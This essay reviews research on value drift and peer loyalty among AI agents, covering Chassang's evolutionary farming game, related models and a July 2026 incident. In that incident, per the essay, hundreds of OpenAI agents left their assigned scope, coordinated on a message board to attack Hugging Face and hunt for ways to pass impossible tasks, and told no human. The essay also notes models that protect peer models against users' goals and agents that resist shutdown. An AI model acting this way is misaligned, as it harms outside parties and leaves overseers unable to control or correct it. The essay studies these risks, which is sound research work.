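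Chassang's proof that every such chain fails starts from the highest rule that any farm still follows. No farm checks whether others follow it, since that check would itself be a higher rule. A farm that drops it therefore loses no partners, and may gain some by being less choosy, so selection never removes it. Once the top rule is gone, no farm checks whether others follow the rule below it, so farms can drop that one too, and so on down to the giving itself. A farm that stops giving when nobody checks also keeps more beer, so it grows faster.

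While every farm still gives, one that has stopped checking its partners does exactly as well as the others, so it spreads only by chance, which can be slow. But each farm that stops checking is a possible partner for a selfish one. If farms give away half of their beer, a rare selfish farm outgrows them once more than half of the population has stopped checking. At that threshold, the selfish farm makes beer in only half of the rounds but invests all of it.

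### A rule that covers itself

The norm enforcer closes the gap by refusing to trade with any farm that drops one of its principles, including the principle of refusing such trade.

Suppose a share u of the farms has defected and the rest are norm enforcers that give away a share s of their beer. Each kind can trade only with its own, so the average investment per farm is

norm enforcer: (1 − s)(1 − u)

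defector: u

The defectors lose ground as long as

u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If norm enforcers give half of their beer, this tipping point comes when a third of farms have defected. When 10% have defected, a norm enforcer invests 0.45 on average and a defector 0.1, so the defectors soon disappear. At 40%, a norm enforcer invests 0.3 and a defector 0.4, so exclusion hurts the norm enforcers more. More generous values are harder to protect, since the tipping point falls from 44% if norm enforcers give a fifth of their beer to 17% if they give four fifths.

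Chassang concludes that a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable, meaning it recovers from any small enough invasion. A population of selfish farms is too, so the game has two stable states, much like the groups that lock in a majority position.

### What repeated mutation does

Recovering from one small invasion guarantees little if rules keep changing. Chassang therefore considers a population of N farms in which one farm is replaced at a time and mutation occasionally turns an enforcer into a selfish farm or the reverse. Chance can then carry the population past the tipping point in either direction, but selfish farms need to grow only to a third of the population, while enforcers starting from a single farm need to reach two thirds.

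The probability that a single newcomer's kind eventually takes over is

selfish farm among enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

enforcer among selfish farms: [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1)

With ten farms and half of the beer going to humans, these probabilities are 2.6% and 0.005%. The first takeover is 512 times as likely as the second. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers is

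(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

or about 0.2% in this example. It shrinks further as the population grows.

The formula gives the share of time that enforcers hold the population in the very long run, but not how soon they lose it. Enforcement makes takeover less likely: a single selfish farm among ten succeeds 2.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a neutral newcomer. With 100 farms, the selfish farm's chance falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If each mutant died out before the next one appeared, the enforcers would last longer than any period of practical interest. Chassang suggests that this kind of analysis may describe the medium run better than the simple stability test. That seems doubtful for large populations with rare mutations. The greater danger is frequent mutation, which can produce many defectors at once.

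### Relaxing the rule when outnumbered

Ordinary enforcers recover badly because they keep giving and refusing when they are few. A lone enforcer among selfish farms has nobody to trade with. The pragmatic norm enforcer changes its behaviour with its share of the population, p. In Chassang's worked example, it does the following:

| Share of pragmatic farms | Trades with | Gives to humans |
|---|---|---|
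| Below 50% | everyone | nothing |
| 50% to 85% | pragmatic farms only | nothing |
| 85% to 95% | pragmatic farms only | a rising share |
| Above 95% | pragmatic farms only | half |

Pragmatic farms then never grow more slowly than selfish ones. When outnumbered, they behave just as selfish farms do. When they make up between 50% and 85% of farms, they keep all their beer and find acceptable partners more often than selfish farms do, so they grow faster. They start giving only when their majority is large enough to make up for the beer they give away. This requires a giving threshold of at least 1/(2 − s), where s is now the largest fraction they ever give, so the threshold must be at least two thirds if they give half.

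Chassang proves that, when mutations are rare, such a population spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state. For ten farms with the thresholds in the table, the same method gives about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary enforcers.

Another calculation, with 30 farms, adds unconditional altruists as a third kind of farm. At a mutation rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of farms are non-selfish in the long run under the pragmatic rule, compared with only about 0.5% under either of the other enforcement rules. At a mutation rate of 10%, the share is 66% under the pragmatic rule and 33 to 35% under the others. However, the non-selfish share includes pragmatic farms that give nothing because too few others are like them. At a share of 66%, most pragmatic farms would usually be below the threshold for giving, so humans might receive very little.

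This complicates the idea that exclusion slows drift. A pragmatic farm that stops giving has not drifted, because it would give again if it had better partners. But an observer who saw only its behaviour could not distinguish it from a selfish farm, and humans go without while it isn't giving. Chassang defends the pragmatic approach by arguing that a principle that allows exceptions under pressure can survive, while an unconditional one may disappear along with the agents that hold it.

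### What the simulated farms did

Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each constitution, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making the decisions. Each run lasted 100 rounds and had 100 farms, which all began with the same constitution. The software replaced 40 farms per round. After each round, each farm had a 25% chance of having the model rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole constitution.

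Each farm's only memory was its constitution, which could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each. Farms also used it to record which seeds grew best, which left less space for values. The constitution resembles the memory files of agents that summarise their own work.

The alignment share is the percentage of all beer that went to humans. Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, also ten times per constitution:

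| Starting constitution | Alignment share, GPT-6 Luna | Alignment share, Qwen3-8B | Beer to humans, Qwen3-8B | Total beer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% | 2,377 | 14,108 |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% | 3,473 | 13,747 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% | 3,649 | 13,490 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 34.4% | 4,741 | 13,793 |

The altruists needed trading partners as much as the others did, yet they drifted furthest, so material dependence alone did not limit drift. It gave the farms a way to pressure each other, which helped only when their rules required them to use it.

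With Qwen, enforcement disrupted little trade. Between 84% and 86% of trades succeeded under every constitution, and the pragmatic farms gave humans twice as much beer as the altruists while producing only 2% less. The production gap was much larger in an earlier run with GPT-5 mini, where the pragmatic farms produced 19% less beer than the altruists, although humans still received about twice as much (5,294 units against 2,524). Trade repeatedly broke down when the pragmatic farms tightened their rules, which made the supply to humans uneven. Chassang suggests that savings might smooth it out.

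None of the constitutions stopped the drift. Late in the GPT-6 Luna runs, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Giving declined gradually as commitments became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds.

Farms kept refusing to trade after losing the generosity that refusal was meant to protect. The norm enforcer's wording may help explain this. Its last principle tests whether a partner is selective, and a farm can pass by being selective about anything. Once farms have rewritten the principle about giving, the remaining rules can still exclude partners without benefiting humans. A group of agents could similarly stop serving a rule's purpose but keep punishing outsiders for breaking the rule.

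Norm enforcers' advantage over plain enforcers is less certain than either group's advantage over altruists. With GPT-5 mini, Chassang tried two ways of choosing which principle to rewrite, running each once. Norm enforcers gave more than enforcers in the first version (30.2% against 22.1%) and less in the second (26.0% against 28.5%). The second version picked only among the principles a farm already had, which should have helped norm enforcers because each principle in a long constitution was then less likely to change than one in a short constitution. Single runs can easily differ this much by chance.

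### How much of this is selection?

The simulation differs from the theory in ways that affect what it can show. One difference is that it has no control group without selection, unlike the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. In the version of the farming game that chooses among all ten slots in the constitution, the model has a 2.5% chance of rewriting any given principle each round. Even if every farm had the same number of successors, only about 8% of principles would remain unrewritten after 100 rounds.

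Unlike the agents in that market, the farms are also told, before each decision about giving, that investing beer brings a chance to win new farms. A farm may therefore give less after reasoning that growth is worth more. The fall from 50% to about 6% could come from selection, biased rewriting, deliberate choice, or some mixture. The differences between constitutions are better evidence about enforcement, since all four populations faced the same pressures.

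Separately, the pragmatic constitution doesn't match the theory. Its farms give 50% if their partner commits to sharing and 30% if not, whereas in the theory they give nothing when outnumbered. Chassang chose 30% because drifting farms in the earlier runs had settled at 10 to 20% instead of zero. The farms apply their full restrictions only if humans received more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Humans received 33% on average, so the full restrictions were probably off much of the time.

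Unlike the others, pragmatic farms were also told the population's average giving and whether their partner had committed to sharing. These facts alone may have reminded the model of its duty to humans. Giving the same information to ordinary enforcers would show how much of the pragmatic farms' lead comes from their rules.

### Values that help the group and values that help outsiders

People have a similar problem with punishment. Someone who punishes a cheat loses something while everybody else benefits, so selection should favour those who leave the job to others. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues proposed a solution in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). Cooperators are at the same disadvantage to cheats however many cheats there are, but punishers lose very little once cheats are rare. Competition between groups can then outweigh the punishers' disadvantage. Groups with punishers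 cooperate more and do better, so their customs spread.

Chassang's norm enforcers have the same advantage when defectors are rare, since they seldom need to refuse a trade. But they would do worse in competition between groups. Beer given to humans doesn't help the farms, so a population that gives away half its beer expands more slowly than a selfish one. As Chassang points out, enforcement here has to sustain a norm that disadvantages the whole group as well as each member.

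This suggests that mutual dependence protects some values much better than others. Agents have their own reasons to exclude a partner that lies to them or delivers bad work, but not one that treats them well and neglects its users. An operator could create such a reason by making a group's resources depend on how well the group serves people, but would then need to keep control of those resources.

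Experiments with reporting systems support the same conclusion. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report each other for breaking rules and removed any agent that was reported. Half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task. In simulated markets for advertising and chatbots, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In a shared fishery, where overfishing hurt every agent, agents fine-tuned the same way mostly reported real violations.

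Refusing a trade is harder to abuse than filing a report, because the refuser also loses the trade. Better design can also make reporting systems more robust. Ye and Steinhardt's best design tracked each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. It removed half as many good agents as the simple system while catching the same share of bad ones.

### Whether language models enforce sensibly

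Agents may also punish too much, or punish the wrong agents. Anagnou and Salge report that when Vallinder and Hughes let agents in their donation game spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too often and lost resources.

Anagnou and Salge also describe a 2024 experiment in which Horiguchi and colleagues found that language-model agents could develop metanorms, which are norms about punishing those who fail to punish. But when the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who tried to punish cheaters. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw punishing cheaters as disruptive. So enforcement, like conformity, can protect a bad norm as effectively as a good one.

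Under the pragmatic rule, agents also have to adjust their sanctions to what others are doing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which tested how language models reason about metanorms in American society, concludes that current models lack this ability. They treat sanctions as an automatic response to a violation, and they expect harsher social reactions than people show. Chassang's constitution makes the adjustment easier by giving the farms a numerical threshold. An agent that had to judge for itself whether its side was outnumbered might keep enforcing when it should relax.

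### What agents can see of each other

Exclusion depends on knowing whom to exclude. In Chassang's theory, every farm can see what type its partner is, and the type fully determines how the partner behaves. The simulated farms instead judged partners by their written commitments, so a farm that promised 40% and gave 10% could still be accepted as a partner.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how much even a small gap in knowledge can matter. In its model, firms buy machines that first copy themselves, then use any remaining capacity to make goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. Humans still control the electricity, so they can unplug a machine.

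If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices can have the same effect as exclusion. A machine that makes extra copies of itself is worth nothing, so firms have no reason to give it much power, and its kind dies out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the extra copies spread. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and people get no goods.

Surprisingly, the same outcome is the only stable one when buyers can see how many copies a machine made, but with a small error. If a machine makes h copies and its output still looks normal with probability G, its kind grows by a factor of at least

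h × G

per generation. Suppose the error can be up to 0.1 in either direction and becomes steadily less likely towards those limits. A machine that makes 10% too many copies looks abnormal half of the time, so this factor is only 0.55. One that makes 1% too many looks abnormal only 0.5% of the time. Its factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. More accurate measurement doesn't prevent this. It only means that the deviations that succeed are smaller.

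The proof works only if errors become gradually rarer as they get larger. If all errors within the range were equally likely, the machine with 1% too many copies would look abnormal 5% of the time, the factor would fall to 0.96, and the proof would fail. But larger errors are often gradually rarer in real measurements, and small departures from a value are usually harder to notice than large ones.

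The farms' constitutions allow such small departures. A farm that reduces its giving from 50% to 40% still satisfies every enforcer and invests a fifth more than before. At best, exclusion can hold giving at 40%, a figure set in constitutions that the farms keep rewriting.

Chassang concedes that an agent may not consult its published constitution at every decision, and that checking whether it does could expose trade secrets. But people form useful judgements about each other's morals without seeing inside each other's heads, and Chassang proposes requiring agents to publish their broad principles as a first step. This is a reasonable answer for serious lapses, but Ely and Szentes' result suggests it would do less against a long series of small ones.

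### Who controls the copying

Chassang assumes that humans write the first constitutions and then lose all control. *The Selfish Machine* objects to evolutionary arguments about AI, arguing that people normally choose which systems to build and copy, and may choose docile and obedient ones. Selection would then work more like the breeding of domestic animals than like competition in the wild. The paper accepts that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, as they do in the farming game. Ely and Szentes' model lies between these cases, because human buyers select the systems but can judge them only by what they can see.

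The farming game also requires production to be spread across many agents. A company that grew both barley and hops would need no partners, so exclusion would not affect it. Chassang accepts this limit but argues that a few companies could supply most of the language models while the agents using them remained numerous and separate.

However, exclusion mainly defends against independent drift, and separate agents on one model may drift together. The formulas assume that farms mutate independently. If an update to the shared model made a third of the farms selfish at once, the population would reach the tipping point in a single step. If the update lowered every farm's standard for what counts as generous, no farm would stand out as one to exclude.

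### How fast the rules change

Chassang chose the high rates of replacement and rewriting to make evolution faster and the simulation cheaper, but they could also affect the outcome. In the simulation, 40% of farms are replaced each round. At that rate, the model's equations imply that a large population of norm enforcers that give half of their beer can use exclusion to keep selfish farms below the tipping point if no more than about 4% of the enforcers turn selfish per round. Above 4%, selfish farms appear faster than exclusion removes them, and the whole population becomes selfish. A population that becomes selfish in the simulation might therefore stay cooperative if its agents revised their principles less often.

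In another respect, the theory is too favorable to enforcers. It assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to become an enforcer as an enforcer is to become selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken or forget a principle and few ways to rediscover it exactly. Language models are trained on a lot of text about charity and business ethics, so a farm might occasionally start giving again, but it would be less likely to reinvent the rule that makes other farms give too.

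## When agents care about their peers

The farms in Chassang's game refuse bad partners because a written rule requires it. But people often behave well because they care about those they work with. If agents cared about each other's welfare, that might hold their values steady even without a rule that excludes bad partners. It might also make them loyal to peers whose values have drifted.

### Why a stake in others could keep an agent steady

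An agent that needs its partners has reason to want them to do well, and it has to work out what they want and expect in order to help them. Its partners plan around it, so it lets them down if its behaviour changes without warning. Because one careless partner can spoil everybody's work, it also has reason to hold the others to shared standards. Agents in such a group would have a motive to avoid drifting and to object when a peer drifts.

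Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, propose that human cooperation began with this kind of dependence. According to their interdependence hypothesis, early humans reached a point where they could no longer feed themselves alone. A hunter who needed a partner to bring down large prey had a direct interest in keeping that partner alive and well, even between hunts. Tomasello and colleagues take the condition for helping from a model by Roberts:

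sB > C

Here C is what the helper gives up, B is what the partner gains, and s is the helper's stake in the partner. With a stake of 0.5, the helper gains by giving up one unit of food if this saves the partner more than two. The partner doesn't have to return the favour, because the helper benefits when they hunt together again, which the partner wants to do anyway. Biologists call such a shared stake fitness interdependence.

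Much of the evidence comes from comparing young children with chimpanzees. Three-year-olds shared food more equally when they had worked together to get it than when they had worked side by side. Chimpanzees rarely let others take food in either case. Children also kept working on a joint task until their partner had been rewarded too, and they often gave a signal before abandoning a joint task. An agent with these habits would be a predictable partner.

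The experiments show that children have these habits, but not that hunting produced them. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) tries to reconcile the hypothesis with a rival account that human cooperation grew out of infants' efforts to win care from adults. If that account is even partly right, needing partners for work may not be enough to make an agent care about them.

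Tomasello and colleagues argue that people in larger groups turned these habits into norms. People enforce the norms because they see a rule-breaker as a threat to the group, and they also punish themselves through guilt. Guilt would be especially useful in an AI agent because it could work when no peer is watching, whereas a shared convention may stop guiding the agent as soon as it works alone.

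In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), the criminologist Travis Hirschi similarly argued that most people obey the law because social bonds restrain them. He described four bonds: attachment to other people, commitment (what a person stands to lose), involvement in ordinary activities, and belief in the rules. An agent with valued partners and a good reputation would have something like attachment and commitment.

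Hirschi thought that attachment to friends restrained young people even when the friends were delinquent. Later studies have generally found that young people with ties to delinquent friends are more delinquent themselves. The dispute matters more for agents because an agent on a long job may have contact only with its peers, while a teenager with delinquent friends usually has parents and teachers as well.

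In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) extend the hopeful argument to machines. They propose building agents that, like animals, must maintain themselves and can fail permanently. Such an agent would try to keep many future options open. If those options depended on other agents, it would have reason to protect those agents' ability to act. It might even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

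Christov-Moore and colleagues offer this as a framework to explore with reinforcement learning, and they accept that agents may gain in the short run by restricting others. Their proposal also creates an obvious problem for operators, because an agent driven to keep itself going has a reason to resist being shut down and, if it cares about its partners, a reason to resist their shutdown too.

### Organic alignment

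The AI start-up Softmax bases its whole approach on mutual dependence. Its *Align to flourish* says that "organic alignment" occurs when individuals who depend on each other take on the shared goal of "the healthy development and flourishing of the group as a whole". Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different things from day to day but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism well.

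Softmax contrasts organic alignment with the usual approach, which it calls hierarchical, where an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that the hierarchical approach works "right up until the rules or person on top are wrong", which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. It expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at learning its role among others. The company trains agents in simple game-like worlds, starting with small groups. It plans to treat successful groups as larger agents that learn to align with each other, until they can align with people.

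It is reasonable to worry that rules will turn out to be wrong, since holding agents to bad values preserves those values. But the body is a less reassuring example than Softmax suggests, because cooperation within a group doesn't protect those outside it. A wolf's cells cooperate almost perfectly, and the wolf still kills deer. Softmax's plan also brings in people only at the end, after the agents have learned to value groups that contain no people.

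Softmax describes organic alignment as a constant process of learning and adapting, so it doesn't offer a fixed reference point either. A group whose members all drifted together could still count as aligned.

### Caring about a peer and wanting what it wants

An agent that cares about a drifting peer's welfare may try to bring it back to its earlier values, while an agent that adopts the peer's goals will drift with it. Similarly, someone who cares about a gambler's welfare will refuse to lend him money for the casino, but someone who has adopted his goals will lend it.

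*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as taking another's perspective. The agent infers how the other sees the world, including what it prefers, and acts to fulfil those preferences. Da Costa and colleagues want agents to do this for people. An agent that did it for a peer would serve whatever the peer currently wanted, including goals the peer had drifted into. The paper also sketches a more cautious agent that tries to minimise others' ill-being, which is closer to caring about their welfare.

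Language-model agents may find it hard to separate what is good for a peer from what it asks for. The gambler's friend knows about his debts and his children, but an agent often knows little about a peer beyond its task and its latest request, so helping the peer will usually mean doing what it asks.

Loyalty can also compete with duties to people outside the group. Tomasello and colleagues note that humans help members of their own group more than outsiders and care more about their reputation among them. They accept that norms can in principle push behaviour in any direction, but argue that human norms grew out of cooperation and so encourage helping. This is much less reassuring for outsiders than for members of the group. In a footnote, they describe two thieves who need each other to eat, because one can pick locks and the other can crack safes. If the police offer each his freedom for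 betraying his partner, neither accepts. Their dependence keeps them loyal to each other but doesn't help the people they rob.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes put protecting another model ahead of the goal a user had given them, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

### A small example

Suppose agent i chooses whatever gives the highest value of

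u_i + a·u_j

where u_i is how well things go for itself and u_j how well they go for its peer j. The number a is its regard for j. At 0 it ignores j, and at 1 it counts j's gains and losses as its own.

Agent i can take a shortcut that saves it 3 points of effort but makes j lose 10 points. The shortcut changes i's total by 3 − 10a, so i holds back if a is above 0.3. Now j asks for help with a project that would give j 10 points and take 3 points of effort from i. Helping changes i's total by 10a − 3, so i joins if a is above 0.3. With these numbers, every agent that cares enough to spare j also cares enough to join j's project. The condition for joining is Roberts's rule with regard in place of the stake.

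So far it makes no difference what the project is. If it costs an outsider 100 points, agent i will still join unless it gives the outsider some weight as well. Call this weight b. Agent i then joins if

10a − 3 − 100b > 0

At a = 0.5, a weight of just over 0.02 on the outsider is enough to stop it. At a = 1, the weight must be more than 0.07. An agent that cares more about its peer therefore also has to care more about outsiders to stay safe.

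Large groups make this much worse. If the project is worth 10 points to each of 700 peers, even a regard of 0.01 for each peer adds 70 points to the total. An agent with so little regard for its peers would take the shortcut at a single peer's expense, yet it would join the project unless it gave the outsider a weight above 0.67, which is 67 times the weight it gives any one peer.

The outcome also depends on how agent i measures j's good. Suppose j has drifted, and its project is worth 10 to it by its current values but −20 by its original ones. If i goes by j's current values, i helps. If i goes by j's original values and a is 0.5, i refuses, and would give up as much as 10 points to prevent the project. Regard restrains drift here only because i judges j by a standard that hasn't drifted.

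Caring about a peer also makes an agent less willing to exclude it. Suppose that if agent i refuses to deal with j, i loses 1 point and j loses 10, but an outsider avoids losing 100. With b = 0.05, i refuses if a is below 0.4. Above that, i keeps dealing with j despite knowing that j is doing harm.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents helped each other, kept promises and made sacrifices for the group during an attack that nobody had authorised. Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI-safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

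OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part. By 13 July, five days later, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

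The board soon had something like managers. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more working time left. The newcomer gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

Mistakes spread along with the work. The newcomer accepted a false belief in the notes about how OpenAI would score the tasks, and much of the board's later effort went into a problem that didn't exist. Chassang reads the incident as ideas, rather than agents, reproducing. The reports don't suggest that any agent made full copies of itself, but agents with visible successes persuaded others to see the task their way.

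The agents also developed rules for working together that let them claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared resource went silent just as the resource disappeared. A teammate had a replacement ready but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so others could object, and then went ahead. The owner later came back and thanked it.

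Other cases went less well. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. After another agent accidentally posted under a peer's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures so others could check who wrote each message.

Many of the agents tried to be predictable and held each other to shared standards, which is much of what the hopeful argument predicts. But most of those standards were about how to work together, and few were about whether the work was acceptable.

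### Promises, sacrifices and refusals

Some experiments could teach the board something useful but would probably make the agent that ran them fail its own task. Recruiters looked for volunteers, mostly among agents with little working time left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to "please honor commit" and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went ahead, though the investigators could not be sure.

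A second agent had plenty of working time left and worried that stopping early would waste its chance, but it agreed after others told it to sacrifice itself. A third accepted a test that might crash it beyond recovery, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, its peers were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Some of these sacrifices needed very little regard for others, even though they look like signs of strong regard. The agent with plenty of time left thought it had probably spoiled its chances, and described its utility as "maybe already near zero". By the rule sB > C, when an agent gives up almost nothing (C), almost any concern for others (s) is enough. Hirschi's theory similarly suggests that an agent that thinks it has already failed has little to lose by breaking rules.

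The rule also fits an agent that proposed one of these experiments and set one up for itself, but cancelled it shortly before finishing. It cancelled because the risk to its own task outweighed the small amount the others would learn.

But a stake in future cooperation can't explain everything. Some agents left information for the others just before their own runs ended, when they could expect no further benefit from the board. One of them called this altruistic in its reasoning. Explicit trades of favours were rare, and the investigators didn't notice agents using others' work without contributing. This behaviour is better evidence that the agents cared about their peers than the sacrifices of agents that had given up on their tasks. But it could also be a trained habit. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, and the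 agents may have taken their peers' requests as instructions.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the board's wider efforts and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

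A few agents did refuse. One judged a peer's activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept taking part but avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's running systems. Chassang quotes another refusal from OpenAI's report, in which an agent called what others were doing "clearly unethical" and added "We won't."

In one case, peers on the board restrained an agent. The agent had found a way to email a researcher and ask for access to some data, but it first asked its peers for consent. One of them vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the agent obeyed. Peers could therefore hold each other to an ethical standard, but the agent that cast the veto was a leading figure in the attack and objected only to the email, not to the attack itself.

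No agent told a human, though the investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. In the small example, this would be like asking the 700 peers to speak for the outsider.

### Did regard cause the attack?

The 90% figure doesn't show that caring about peers led the agents to take part. About 95% of those involved ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 533 agents amount to far fewer independent cases. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. A tendency that recurs in new groups probably comes more from the model than from any one group.

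The 1,200 agents on the board were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, either. The developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for other ways to pass. They usually found the board during that search. Many had therefore begun looking for ways to cheat before they met any peers, so the board can't have caused them to start.

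The rise in participation may also reflect the spread of an opportunity more than a change in values. Participation stayed at about 20% until one agent confirmed that a method worked, then quickly rose to over 90%. The simpler explanation is that many agents were already willing but had lacked the means, though their priorities could have shifted that fast.

Their stated reasons point in the same direction. The investigators had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

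| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the tasks were scored | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected something that could help with their own task, and an agent that gains enough for itself will join even if it doesn't care about others at all. Caring about others could still have swayed some close decisions, and it probably mattered more in the experiments that put an agent's own task at risk. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

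The labels also come from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. Some of the apparent altruism could therefore come from its generous interpretation of the records. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the real reasons for its actions.

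The incident also doesn't show lasting value drift. The agents departed from their instructions, but the investigators didn't test the same agents on a new task away from the board, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted, as it did in De Marzo and colleagues' Gemma groups.

The investigators report no comparison with isolated agents, which would be needed to separate these explanations. A researcher could give the same impossible tasks to three sets of agents in a sealed simulation. The first set would work alone and receive the same opportunity in a plain document. The second would also see that peers had taken it. In the third, joining would help those peers but not the agent itself. If the lone agents joined nearly as often as the others, the cause would lie in the model and the tasks. If the second set joined much more often than the first, that would suggest imitation.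 High participation in the third would suggest that the agents care about their peers. Researchers can't run this test on the main model from July, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.
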